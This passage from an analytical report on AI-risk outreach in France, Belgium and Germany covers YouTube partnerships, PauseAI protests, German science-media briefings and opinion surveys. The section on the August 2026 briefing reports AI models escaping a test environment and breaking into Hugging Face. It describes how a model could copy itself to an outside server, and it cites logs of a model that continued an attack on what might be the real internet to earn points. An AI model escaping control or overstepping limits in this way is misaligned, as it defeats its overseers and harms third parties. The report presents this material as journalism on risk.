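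For comparison, CeSIA estimated that the American foundation Open Philanthropy was giving the science channel Kurzgesagt about $2 million a year for around ten videos with 5 million views each. That is $0.04 a view, four times CeSIA's own figure and about twice its median. CeSIA admits that it doesn't know the details of the sponsorship. It is also comparing a forecast with views that Kurzgesagt has actually had.

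The two prices also cover different work. Kurzgesagt's funders help pay for research, scripts and animation. CeSIA's advice is cheap largely because the creators pay for those themselves and recover the money from advertisers. Drew Spartz, who runs the English-language channel AI Species, says YouTube advertising typically brings in $3 to $10 per 1,000 views on long videos. At those rates, 4 million views would earn between $12,000 and $40,000, before any sponsorship.

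### Quality-adjusted viewer minutes

Cost per view counts a ten-second view the same as an hour-long one. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025) proposed a measure that accounts for time and quality. Marcus Abramovitch developed the measure with Austin Chen of Manifund, the crowdfunding site where CeSIA posted its proposal. They wanted to publish estimates for AI safety that donors could check and change, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. Manifund raises money for AI safety videos and was considering a fellowship for creators, so the evaluators had a stake in the field.

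Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length in minutes × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Dividing the result by the cost in dollars gives a figure for comparing channels. The three quality weights work as follows:

- Qa is the value of the audience. A person picked at random from the world's population scores 1, and someone with more influence or money scores higher. Abramovitch expects most values to fall between 1 and 10.
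- Qf is how well the video conveys its message, and how important that message is, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, a British YouTuber who has explained AI safety for about a decade. If you would give up four minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its Qf is 0.25.
- Qm is how far the message matches what the person doing the rating wants people to hear. It runs from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the exact opposite.

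Abramovitch took view counts and video lengths from YouTube and assumed that the average viewer watches 33% of a video, unless the creator sent him better data. For people who worked unpaid, he counted a market salary as a cost, since they could have earned money elsewhere. He then subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from the costs.

Abramovitch found that good AI safety channels produce roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. Channels that earn money from their content did best, along with well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and very short clips did worse. Rational Animations, which had received about $4.4 million, ranked eighth despite having the most views.

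He compared these results with other ways of buying attention. Paying people the average world income to watch videos would get about 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting videos through YouTube advertising would get about 8. A Super Bowl advert would also get about 8, or 24 if one American viewer counts as three average people. None of these figures includes the cost of making the video.

The gap is smaller than it looks because the figures of 8 and 10 are plain minutes, whereas the channels' figures include the audience weight, which Abramovitch set to at least 2 for every channel. If YouTube adverts reached the same sort of people, they would deserve a similar weight. A separate argument for the channels is that people who choose a video probably pay more attention than people waiting for an advert to end.

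### Applying the formula to Ego's video

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the analysis appeared as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, one commenter guessed that persuading established YouTubers to cover a subject might be more cost-effective than funding a whole channel, and said that France had "some pretty impressive examples". Neither Abramovitch nor CeSIA has published a cost-effectiveness calculation for the Ego video, but a rough one is possible.

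CeSIA doesn't give the video's length, so this estimate assumes that it ran for 20 minutes and that viewers watched 33% of it on average. Four million views then make 26.4 million viewer minutes. The audience weight is 2, the lowest that Abramovitch gave any channel. The weight for the fidelity of the message is 0.4, since he put almost every channel below 0.5, and the weight for alignment with the donor's views is assumed to be 0.75. Multiplied together, the weights come to 0.6, which gives an estimate of 15.8 million quality-adjusted minutes, or half that if the video was 10 minutes long.

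The cost is harder to estimate. CeSIA spent 20 hours on this video but about 100 hours on its early outreach as a whole, and a fair estimate should include the hours spent on less successful videos. Ego's costs are not public. The table uses an assumed cost of $100,000, roughly what 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, spent on one expensive video about AI.

| What counts as the result | Cost included | Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar |
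|---|---|---|
| The whole video | 20 hours of advice ($800) | about 19,800 |
| The whole video | all 100 hours of early outreach ($4,000) | about 4,000 |
| The whole video | 20 hours of advice and assumed production costs ($100,800) | about 160 |
| Only an improvement in fidelity from 0.3 to 0.4 | all 100 hours of early outreach ($4,000) | about 1,000 |

The highest figure for Ego's video is more than 100 times the lowest. With production costs included, the video does about as well as the good English-language channels. It looks far better than any of them if CeSIA takes credit for every minute watched and counts only its own time.

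The last row probably describes CeSIA's role in this case most fairly. CeSIA reports that it checked facts, worked on the argument and suggested angles. It doesn't claim to have given Ego the idea, and he might well have made a video on AI anyway. Its contribution would then be the difference between the video he made and the one he would have made alone. That difference could matter a great deal, because even a small correction reaches millions of people. Measuring it would require comparing drafts of the script from before and after the advice, which CeSIA hasn't published.

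Under the same assumptions, CeSIA's proposed six-month project would yield 220 minutes per dollar at its median forecast and 330 to 440 at the mean. That would place it among the better options in Abramovitch's ranking, provided that the creators would not have covered AI without CeSIA's encouragement.

### Objections to the measure

Several creators disputed their scores. Michaël Trazzi, who runs The Inside View, received a combined quality weight of 0.1 for his TikTok clips and 0.2 for his YouTube channel. Using the same definitions, he gave himself 1.0 and 2.7. He had first given the clips 2.0, but halved that after another commenter called his fidelity score unreasonable for TikTok. Trazzi and the original scorer had both thought hard about the weights, and they still disagreed by a factor of ten or more.

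Abramovitch replied that people were meant to disagree. He had published the spreadsheet so that donors could enter their own weights, and he called the alignment weight perhaps the most subjective of the three. Chen added that they were more confident in the relative ranking of the channels than in the value of one quality-adjusted minute. Letting donors change the weights answers the complaint about values, but a donor who uses the published ranking without changing them also adopts Abramovitch's values.

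Abramovitch's audience weight, Qa, is a particular problem for public outreach. Robert Miles received 12 and Rational Animations 4, a gap that Trazzi thought too large. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, most of them at a shared workspace and a social event in San Francisco. Everyone mentioned Miles, and some worked in AI safety because of his videos. This is a reason to value Miles's audience when recruiting researchers, but if the aim is an informed electorate, a nurse in Lille matters as much as a computer science student in Paris. Abramovitch also suggested income per head as a rough guide to an audience's value, which would make a viewer in Geneva worth many times one in Dakar watching the same French video. An organiser who wants to inform the public could set Qa to 1 for everyone.

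The data also had errors. Trazzi said that his TikTok viewing time was too low by a factor of about ten. Even with Abramovitch's way of counting costs, he calculated that the clips had produced 160 minutes per dollar before weighting, not 18. Miles wrote that the analysis had overstated his funding by a factor of 3.3 and left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. With both corrections, he would be at least 12 times as cost-effective as stated. Chen said the cost estimate was meant to include income Miles gave up, and Abramovitch said he would update the figures as creators sent him data. These errors were larger than most differences between channels, so the first ranking was a poor basis for choosing among them.

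Other commenters objected to counting every minute equally, because the hundredth minute someone watches probably changes their mind less than the first. One ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, and Trazzi's TikTok clips went from near the bottom to first place, with 217 views per dollar against 36 for the next channel. Abramovitch answered that people take action after long engagement with a subject and rarely after a one-minute clip. He thought the value of extra minutes declined only slightly, and he called his preference for videos of 5 to 30 minutes a "very weak claim".

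The most serious objection is that viewer minutes don't measure how much people learn. One commenter compared them to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Another pointed out that YouTube gives creators no information on whether viewers understood anything, and thought the analysis really measured cost per view. Abramovitch agreed that viewer minutes were an imperfect proxy for engagement and expected later studies to go further. He intended to give more weight to books and articles, because reading takes more effort.

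80,000 Hours estimated that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely to belong to the audience it wants and are probably less engaged, although most would never have found the website. At these rates, the 440,000 hours that people may have spent watching Ego's video would be worth between about 1,500 and 147,000 hours of reading. The range is too wide for a donor to use it to decide whether to pay for videos or articles. The estimate also reflects the charity's goal of helping people choose careers, and an organisation that wants to inform voters might value watching and reading quite differently.

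Emails to politicians are easier to count than learning. Trazzi described a video by the YouTuber Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or 2.5%. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations reached far more people but led to fewer emails, which he attributed to the first video's single-minded focus on getting viewers to send an email. Counting emails is a good way to measure a campaign with a specific request, but a video meant to help people form their own opinion might succeed without leading to any.

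In a comment on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Barten put the Existential Risk Observatory's newspaper work at 254 minutes per dollar, before any adjustment for quality, and warned that his readership figures might be too high. He also recommended measuring changes of mind by surveying people before and after they watch a video, as his group had done. Its surveys lacked a comparison group, but similar surveys of Ego's viewers would still be more informative than a count of minutes.

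### Control, tone and luck

An adviser can correct a script but can't stop a creator from publishing it. CeSIA expects about one video in six to fall below its standards, either because the creator simplifies too much or because the video takes a different line from what CeSIA had in mind. It says it was satisfied with both documented videos, though it found IA Mania's more challenging because of his earlier enthusiasm for rapid AI development. If too many videos turned out badly, it would choose its partners more carefully.

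Audiences vary so much that a failure rate of one in six could mislead, though it may be acceptable for videos of similar size. If the poor video were the one with 4 million views, it would outweigh all the accurate ones, and a correction on CeSIA's website would reach almost none of its viewers. CeSIA would do well to spend more of its time on the creators with the largest audiences, as it did with Ego.

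Working with someone like IA Mania may still be worthwhile. His followers had been hearing that AI should develop faster, so they were probably less familiar with the risks than the audience of a channel about those risks. A video that CeSIA considers adequate might teach those 25,000 viewers more than an excellent one would teach people who already agree.

CeSIA also acknowledges that frightening videos can leave people paralysed or defensive, and that creators may need to suggest something viewers can do (a later section covers experiments on fear and framing). Its only example is its advice to Ego, and viewers' reactions to that change are unknown. Creators have an incentive to resist such advice because alarming titles attract clicks.

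Some French viewers are tired of the alarm. In *L'IA et le mythe du combat ultime*, an essay on LinuxFr, a French website about free software, a viewer complains that YouTubers keep predicting the end of the world, with AI as the latest threat. The essay responds to a video by another French channel, The Flares, which the viewer considered very well made. This is one person's opinion, and CeSIA is not known to have advised on the video. But it suggests that even a well-made video can seem like one more prophecy, especially to people who know something about computers.

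The remaining risk is that Ego's success was luck, and CeSIA says it can't promise to repeat it. It plans to build a steady supply of collaborations with creators whose audiences are predictable. That plan depends on one employee persuading busy people who receive many requests. The $36,000 would pay for six months of attempts, which would also show how often creators accept and what usually happens when they do.

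### CeSIA's outreach since the Ego video

CeSIA promised to test different kinds of creators, messages and formats, and to publish the results. It also planned to count collaborations and media mentions and to analyse the comments under videos. This would not have measured knowledge directly, but it would have given other organisations a much better idea of what to expect. The grant application seems to have closed without full funding, since a commenter later asked CeSIA to reopen it so that he could pay for the project.

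By July 2026, CeSIA was reporting on a different kind of outreach. That month's issue of its newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts"), opens by comparing AI with aviation and doesn't mention YouTubers. European rules require any single failure that could destroy a large airliner to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and the regulator's own pilots take part in test flights. By contrast, providers of the most powerful AI models assess themselves, using thresholds of acceptable risk that they have set. The newsletter notes that an outside body must certify even bags of cement before they can be sold in Europe.

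The newsletter skilfully explains a dispute about regulation to general readers, without requiring any knowledge of AI. It is also advocacy, since the comparison leads to an open letter in which CeSIA and six other European organisations asked the president of the European Commission on 9 July to enforce the EU's AI Act diligently. The newsletter answers three common complaints about the law, each time in the law's favour.

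Most of the issue is a digest of the month's news in French, followed by an English translation. At least 11 of its 16 news items cite English-language sources, such as Bloomberg and *The New York Times*. A reliable summary in French is useful to readers who would struggle with those articles, and it costs far less to produce than a video. But a newsletter reaches people who have already decided to subscribe, whereas Ego's followers came across the subject because someone they liked made a video about it.

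CeSIA also describes work on an international ban on the most dangerous uses of AI, and an analysis of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance. Safety came up in 73% of the submissions, and nine in ten contained at least one proposed measure. CeSIA presents the analysis as showing what the world wants. The submissions came from governments, companies, universities and civil society organisations that chose to take part, so they provide little evidence of what the French public wants or whether it has heard of the proposals.

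## Protests and petitions: the pause campaigns in Europe

CeSIA's open letter asked the European Commission to enforce an existing law. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands, wants a new international treaty to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its volunteers hand out leaflets, give interviews, write to politicians and demonstrate. They inform people about AI extinction risk partly to recruit them.

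Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he was worried about AI. According to the group's *About Us* page, its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later it coordinated protests in thirteen countries, including Germany, Norway and Brazil. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory now sits on its board.

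The fullest account of the movement is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 funding appeal by da Rui and Maxime Fournes, who ran the French group before becoming PauseAI's chief executive. The appeal lists many activities, but it was written to persuade donors, and most of its claims about results are the organisers' own.

### The national groups

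PauseAI has more than fifteen national groups, including those in France, Germany, Czechia, Romania, Sweden and Serbia. Newer groups have started in Spain and Belgium. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach.

Most national groups depend on volunteers. PauseAI gives them leaflet and poster templates, coaching, small grants and a common strategy, which they may adapt to local conditions. A new group can copy the movement's website code and translate the text, or build its own site, as the French did. To expand into a new city, the German group finds a willing local leader, often through existing AI safety circles, and sends a full-time volunteer to help with leaflets and the first event. The new group then joins a monthly call with the others.

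da Rui and Fournes count "thousands of supporters and volunteers" worldwide and about 200 applications to volunteer each month. They give no breakdown by country, except that the French group has more than a hundred paying members. It is also the first group to support itself financially, and it employs its own staff.

The whole movement spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, or about $13,000 per country per year if spread evenly over fifteen countries. Fournes worked full-time without pay for two years and other organisers still do, so a charity that had to hire people to do the same work would need a much larger budget.

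### Why campaigners want a crowd

PauseAI bases its case for protest on how politicians behave. Da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, believes most of it and does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry her government is courting, and none of her voters have written to her about AI. They say they encountered this problem in Brussels in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

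On this view, a protest shows politicians how many voters care about AI and how strongly. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that leaders notice movements that display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. PauseAI tries to display all four and mostly leaves detailed policy proposals to other organisations.

Da Rui and Fournes write that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand" and can't rally behind a carefully hedged set of options. They regard a pause as a means to an end and would support a better means if one appeared. Someone who sees only the placards won't learn that, or that experts disagree about the danger.

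The demand is also less clear than it looks. PauseAI Global says the pause would last until binding international safety standards are in place, but the movement's *About Us* page calls for a pause until developers can prove that frontier AI (the most advanced systems) is safe and until it is under democratic control. Governments might agree on standards within a few years, whereas proof of safety might never come. People deciding whether to sign a petition have good reason to ask which pause they would be supporting.

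### Two demonstrations in Brussels

PauseAI has demonstrated outside the European Parliament at least twice in 2026. For the first protest, on 23 February, it called on the European Union to start negotiating a global treaty to pause AI development beyond the current state of the art. The pause would depend on progress in safety research. The group also wanted international monitoring of computing power, mandatory safety evaluations and more democratic control over AI.

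The organisers planned an hour of speeches beside a large black box representing the opacity of AI systems. The speeches were to be mainly in English, with leaflets in English and French. This suits the parliamentary staff and journalists in the square, but it is a poor way to reach the Belgian public, most of whom speak Dutch.

The protest followed a weekend of training for about eighty people from fifteen countries, and a conference inside the Parliament that morning. Stuart Russell gave the main speech at the conference, and eight of the Parliament's 720 members attended. Da Rui and Fournes say the conference led Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the AI Act through the Parliament, to suggest extending the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The extended code would restrict development once systems passed certain levels of capability. They don't say what he thought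 beforehand. The effect on the movement is easier to trace, since people who had attended the training founded PauseAI Belgium within weeks.

That group's coordinator, Didier Coeurnelle, spoke at the second protest, on 21 September. Clubic, a French technology website, quotes him as saying that nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of exploding in flight. He was referring to an estimate from within Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, that AI has a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned two weeks earlier, saying that AI development was out of control.

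The plane comparison is easy to remember and doesn't depend on the exact figure. Half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the risk at 5% or less, but few people would board a plane with a one-in-twenty chance of exploding either. However, the comparison may lead listeners to think that someone has measured the danger. Engineers can calculate the risk of a crash from tests and millions of past flights, while estimates of AI extinction risk are personal judgements.

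Clubic covers the protest in three sentences of an article about an opinion poll, and reports neither the turnout nor any response from the Parliament. Any change in EU policy would be hard to attribute to the protest, because Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had already supported slowing AI development in her annual speech to the Parliament.

### Jobs, emails and professors

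The French group takes a different approach in its part of an international campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", starting with employment and moving on to extinction. The group held demonstrations in three cities at once, found six partner organisations and collected more than seventy personal testimonies. *Le Monde* publicised the group's survey of the public, and *Le Nouvel Obs* printed an opinion article. Supporters sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to politicians and other decision-makers.

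Starting with jobs probably brings in people who would ignore a leaflet about extinction. They are less certain to support a pause, since the job warnings Menon and Zhang tested barely affected Americans' policy views. The French campaign also moves from losing a job to losing control of AI, and a reader could easily accept the warning about jobs without accepting the one about control.

French campaigners also face opposition from Mistral AI, the leading French developer, which rejects a pause. According to Clubic, Mistral accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. A campaign that repeats warnings from American AI companies has to answer that accusation, especially in a country that hopes to have its own leading AI company.

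The group has had some success with the media. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* reports about 30 articles in the French press on the group's protests, and says that many podcast episodes with Fournes passed 100,000 views. An hour-long interview gives him time to explain an argument that is too long for a placard. But ten episodes with 100,000 views each would together have only a quarter of the views of Ego's video.

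In Germany, the campaigners have focused more on reaching politicians and professors than on drawing large numbers of supporters. They briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, and persuaded 152 professors to sign a statement asking the government to support "red lines", or firm limits on AI. A newsletter from *Die Zeit* and several national radio programmes mentioned the statement. Professors' signatures may persuade German readers more than placards held by strangers, though nobody has tested this.

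Da Rui and Fournes argue that letters impress politicians because voters have taken the time to find out whom to write to and think about what to say. But their groups now use Activoice, which lets a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute. This will increase the number of emails but make each one weaker evidence that the sender cares. The French total is also modest compared with the roughly 2,000 emails that Trazzi credited to a single English-language YouTube video.

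### Whether small protests backfire

Some people who worry that AI could cause human extinction think PauseAI started protesting too early. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, an essay from early 2025, argues that protests work by showing people how many others share their concern. A few people will demonstrate alone, some will join a small crowd, and others will join only a large one. Suppose 25 people turn up to the first protest and 20 more are willing to join a crowd of that size. The second protest will have 45 people, but if everyone else is waiting for a crowd of 100, the protests will stop growing.

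The essay says that most of the public knew too little about AI for such a movement to grow. It also warns that if people first hear about extinction risk from what look like fringe protesters, later and better arguments may fail. It cites research suggesting that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and best of all at the first attempt.

That last step is doubtful. In the essay's summary, the research concerns people who resist persuasion because they already know a lot, and someone who walks past thirty people with placards has learned very little. They may still come to associate the subject with cranks, but that is a separate claim, and the essay offers no evidence for it.

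A protest organiser replied in the comments that small protests are the only way to get to big ones, and that the fear of a backlash was baseless. Another commenter disagreed, citing German protests against a new railway station in Stuttgart that were large almost from the start. A third pointed out that southern Germany already had a long tradition of environmental protest. Barten agreed with the essay that activism won't really work until the public is informed, but thought that groups like PauseAI help inform it.

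The organiser put attendance in San Francisco at a steady 25 to 40, which fits the essay's warning about a movement that stops growing. In London, turnout has since risen. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British group's largest protest a year earlier had drawn fewer than 50 people. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people marching past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February 2026. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that "hundreds" marched again after that summer's AI incidents.

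Small protests in London didn't prevent larger ones, but they may not have caused them either. Public awareness of AI risk was rising over the same period, at least in the United States, and the essay had said that protests would grow once awareness did. PauseAI also shared the February march with Pull the Plug and other groups, some of which focus on everyday harms. The organisers say that at a citizens' assembly after the march, people who had come because of those harms ended up supporting a pause. London has far more AI companies and English-speaking supporters than Prague or Madrid, so its turnout is a poor guide to what groups in those cities can expect.

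Joining forces with other causes makes a crowd larger but harder to interpret, because a politician who counts 300 marchers can't tell how many are worried about their jobs. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances.

PauseAI takes the risk to its reputation seriously. Each national group uses the name under a licence that the global organisation can withdraw, and members sign a code of conduct. Da Rui and Fournes promise to disown anyone who advocates violence, and they avoid alliances built on general hostility to AI. Local groups pass important press requests up to the global communications director. This keeps the message consistent but could delay a reply to a journalist who needs a quote in Romanian that afternoon.

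These rules can't determine how protesters come across in the news. Yeni Şafak quotes three London marchers, one of whom said twice that his fears sounded like science fiction. He also said that many experts were warning of superintelligence within as little as a year or two. Readers may find his admission candid, or they may remember only the comparison to science fiction.

### What PauseAI measures

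da Rui and Fournes report numbers of emails, signatures, articles and participants. They report no survey of whether a protest, leaflet or petition changed what anyone knew or thought about AI. Until the first campaign with Activoice, in early 2026, PauseAI couldn't even track how many people took part in its campaigns.

The appeal cites research on how movements recruit. Doug McAdam studied people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in the American South in 1964. All believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were going and experience of organising. This suggests that a new group in Madrid will grow faster through its members' friends than through leaflets. The study doesn't show how the larger audience, people who only hear about a protest, reacts to it.

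Opinion polls can't easily show what effect the protests had on the public. Clubic reports a poll in which nearly half of French adults wanted a pause, but the interviews ended six days before the September protest in Brussels, and people had heard a great deal about AI from other sources that summer. Comparing French cities with and without a demonstration wouldn't work well either, because most residents never notice a protest by a few dozen people.

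A randomised experiment would be more informative. PauseAI could show one group of French adults a real news report about one of its protests, a second group a report of similar length in which a scientist makes the same demand, and a third an article about something else. It could ask all three groups whether they support a pause, what experts disagree about and whether they take people who warn about AI seriously. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could detect a difference of ten percentage points. A further version could change the reported crowd from 300 people to 30, which would test directly whether small protests put people off.

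## Germany: informing the public through science journalists

The Science Media Center Germany (SMC), a non-profit organisation with its newsroom in Cologne, brings researchers and reporters together. Unlike PauseAI, it does not campaign, and the reporters decide what, if anything, to publish.

Germany's association of science journalists had the idea for the centre, and a private foundation, the Klaus Tschira Stiftung, promised the money to start it. The centre's job is to give journalists quick access to expert assessments, above all when new or disputed findings make headlines.

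Transcripts of two Science Media Center Germany briefings show how it has handled AI risk. *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023) is from a briefing on 1 December 2023 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which one speaker defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026) is from a briefing on 25 August 2026 about large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

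### How a briefing works

The SMC invites three or four researchers to a video call of about an hour. One of its technology editors moderates, first asking each researcher a prepared question so that everyone listening has the basics. Journalists then type their own questions. In 2026 they could also vote for the questions they most wanted answered. Both briefings ran out of time before the researchers had answered every question.

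Afterwards the journalists receive a recording and a transcript. In 2026 Science Media Center Germany promised a machine-made transcript as soon as possible and an edited one later that day. The centre warns that the machine-made version contains errors. It misspells one speaker's name and puts part of an answer under the moderator's name. A reporter on a deadline would be wise to check any quotation against the recording.

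The SMC chooses the experts, but there is no explanation of how in either transcript. In 2023 it invited an ethicist and three AI researchers, and in 2026 three AI researchers. Only Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning in Darmstadt, took part both times. All of the experts spoke German, so reporters could quote them without translating. Inviting only German speakers also rules out most of the world's best-known researchers, whether or not they are alarmed about AI.

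Reporters also get advice on how to cover the subject. In 2023 the moderator asked how reporters could spot important developments early. Holger Hoos, an AI researcher in Aachen, told them not to rely on websites where anyone can post an unreviewed paper. Kersting said they should build a network of researchers they could call to ask whether a claim made sense.

### December 2023: a ban or science fiction

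The 2023 briefing took place shortly after OpenAI had dismissed and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and amid rumours about a secret OpenAI algorithm called Q*. The moderator, Bastian Zimmermann, acknowledged the common objection that talk of superintelligence distracts from bias and from the market power of a few companies. He said the SMC now thought it possible to discuss AGI without hiding those problems.

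Hoos took the most drastic position, wanting a ban on research that aims to create AGI, much as Germany already bans human cloning, because he thought society was nowhere near ready to handle it responsibly. He saw no technical reason why progress should stop once AI matched humans, and he thought a sufficiently intelligent system could get around many of its safeguards. He didn't believe AGI was close, but he compared waiting until it was to not taking asteroids seriously until astronomers have found one that will hit in three years.

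Jessica Heesen, an ethicist in Tübingen, described a popular scenario in which an AI asked to find a remedy for lung cancer starts killing everyone, because dead people don't get lung cancer. She called this science fiction and completely unrealistic. She was also suspicious of "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. She said companies imagine an evil superintelligence and conveniently supply the tools to deal with it. But she also said that AI systems could get out of control through feedback loops, and that this was an important question of product safety.

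Kersting didn't expect to see AGI in his lifetime. He feared that open letters about AGI had equated a hypothetical danger with climate change. Marcus Liwicki, who works in Sweden, thought that AI could drift away from human values if people were no longer involved in correcting it, but he considered that rather unrealistic for now.

The panelists agreed on more than these positions suggest. Hoos agreed that other problems were more urgent, such as the use of AI to manipulate the 2024 elections. He thought that some researchers should study the risks of AGI, but that the subject must not dominate public debate. A reporter who quoted only his call for a ban would have misrepresented him.

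Some of the panel's technical judgements at the 2023 briefing were soon outdated, and articles based on the briefing would have given readers little warning that models would become good at mathematics. Liwicki said that language models only reproduced what they had read, so a model trained on enough mathematics exams could eventually do mathematics without being intelligent. Hoos thought that Q*, which was said to be good at mathematics, was "marketing hot air" as far as anyone outside OpenAI could tell. At the 2026 briefing, Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group on AI safety in Tübingen, said that with two years of a different kind of training, models had gone from being unable to do mathematics to understanding it very well at university level.

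### August 2026: losing a model

By the second briefing, reporters could ask about a real incident. That summer, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic had reported three cases of its own. The moderator, Samantha Hofmann, asked Geiping how likely a loss of control was and what it would look like.

He answered only the second part. He said that in practice people would "lose" a model. Hofmann asked what that meant, and he explained that a model with access to the internet and to the server it runs on might copy itself to a rented server elsewhere. This was still hypothetical, but he called it a question for the next year.

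Geiping also explained why a model might ignore a restriction. Developers now train models by rewarding them for solving large numbers of tasks, which can make a model better at finding solutions than at considering what is allowed. He described logs from Britain's AI safety institute in which a model noticed that its target might be the real internet and not a simulation, but continued its attack because it could earn points.

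Kersting objected when Geiping spoke of the models' "motivation". He said the word implies self-interest and some self-awareness, and nobody knows whether the models have either. Geiping replied that the word didn't matter much, because the model had a task and getting onto the internet was a step towards completing it. The exchange is useful to anyone writing about loss of control because Geiping explains the danger without assuming that machines want anything.

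Kersting also compared the incidents to a crash test in which a car goes through the wall and hits a spectator. People would ask what was wrong with the safety precautions rather than marvel at how capable the car was. Anne Lauscher, a professor in Hamburg, similarly thought the risk came from how people deploy models and which tools they give them, not from greater capability in itself. Geiping stressed that capability did matter, since models from six months earlier couldn't have worked long enough to find the weaknesses.

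The speakers also covered everyday harms. Lauscher said language models still showed gender bias and worked less well for dialect speakers. She said safety filters also wrongly blocked requests that mentioned certain groups. She pointed out that reporters knew about the Hugging Face incident largely from OpenAI, which gained publicity from its own account. She called for more independent tests, and Kersting wanted Germany to set up its own AI safety institute.

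In 2023 the panel discussed loss of control as a distant consequence of AGI, with references to asteroids, cloning and Hollywood. In 2026 it was discussed as a specific failure that might happen within a year, but nobody raised extinction, whereas the 2023 panel had considered a scenario in which AI kills everyone. Readers of an article based on the 2026 briefing could learn how a model might escape, but not why some researchers think an escape could end in human extinction.

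The summer's incidents explain much of this change, but the briefings also had different subjects and mostly different speakers. Neither Hoos nor Heesen took part in 2026, so the transcripts can't show whether they had changed their minds. Kersting's view had changed little. In 2023 he said that AI couldn't bake a pizza, and in 2026 he said that it could explain how to bake one but had no oven.

### What Germans say they know

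More than 90% of people in Germany aged 14 and over say they have at least some knowledge of AI, according to *Knowledge about AI*, an indicator from bidt, a Bavarian institute that studies digitalisation. Just under 7% have heard of AI but don't know what it is, and about 0.5% have never heard of it. The share who don't know what AI is rises to about a third among older respondents and a fifth among people with less education. Since the national share is only about 7%, these older respondents can make up at most about a fifth of the population.

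These figures suggest that journalists rarely need to introduce AI from scratch. They don't show that people understand it, because bidt's respondents rated their own knowledge. "Some knowledge" could mean using a chatbot for homework or being able to explain how developers train one. People who know little about a subject also struggle to judge how much they don't know, and some will be embarrassed to admit ignorance of such a widely discussed topic.

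In a 2019 British study, only about half of the people asked to say what AI was gave a plausible definition, and a quarter thought mainly of robots. That was in another country and before ChatGPT, so Germans today would probably do better. But a German survey could easily add a similar question, and another on what experts dispute about losing control of AI.

CAIS, an internet research centre in Bochum, tracked German opinion on AI through a project called MeMo:KI, short for "opinion monitor on artificial intelligence". In September 2022 it opened a public dashboard covering topics such as whether Germans thought AI should make decisions for people, how much they knew about AI and whether they had heard about it in the news. By early February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, almost 30% of Germans knew of it. The project also published findings on AI in art, sustainability and energy.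 Asking about both news and knowledge could help to show whether coverage informs people, though those who already know more about AI may simply notice more news about it.

### Risk and benefit in German eyes

The most detailed picture comes from *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,100 adults from an online panel, chosen to resemble the German population in age, gender, education and other characteristics. Each participant was given 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI would do or be in ten years. Participants rated how likely, risky and useful each one was, and how positive or negative it was overall.

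The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. A likelihood score of +18 therefore means that the average answer leaned slightly towards "will happen", not that 18% of people expect it to happen.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +68 | +68 | −27 | −66 |
| destroys many jobs | +46 | +49 | −14 | −34 |
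| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | +57 | −24 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | +42 | −29 | −43 |
| administers justice | −29 | +65 | −26 | −43 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +47 | +21 | +32 | +16 |
| *Average of all 71 statements* | +13 | +35 | −5 | −20 |

About 230 people rated each statement, so chance alone could move a score by seven or eight points. The scores for losing control of AI and for the destruction of humanity differ by much more than that. On average, respondents leaned towards expecting the first but not the second. Outreach on AI extinction risk in Germany may therefore need to spend less time arguing that people could lose control of AI and more time explaining how that could lead to extinction.

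The risk scores are harder to interpret. Participants rated an AI that destroys humanity as less risky than one that administers justice. The low likelihood of destruction doesn't seem to explain this, because they thought AI judges were even less likely. They also gave "creates valuable works of art that are traded for money" a lower score for benefit (−38) than the destruction of humanity. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick reactions rather than careful judgements and reveals little about people's reasons.

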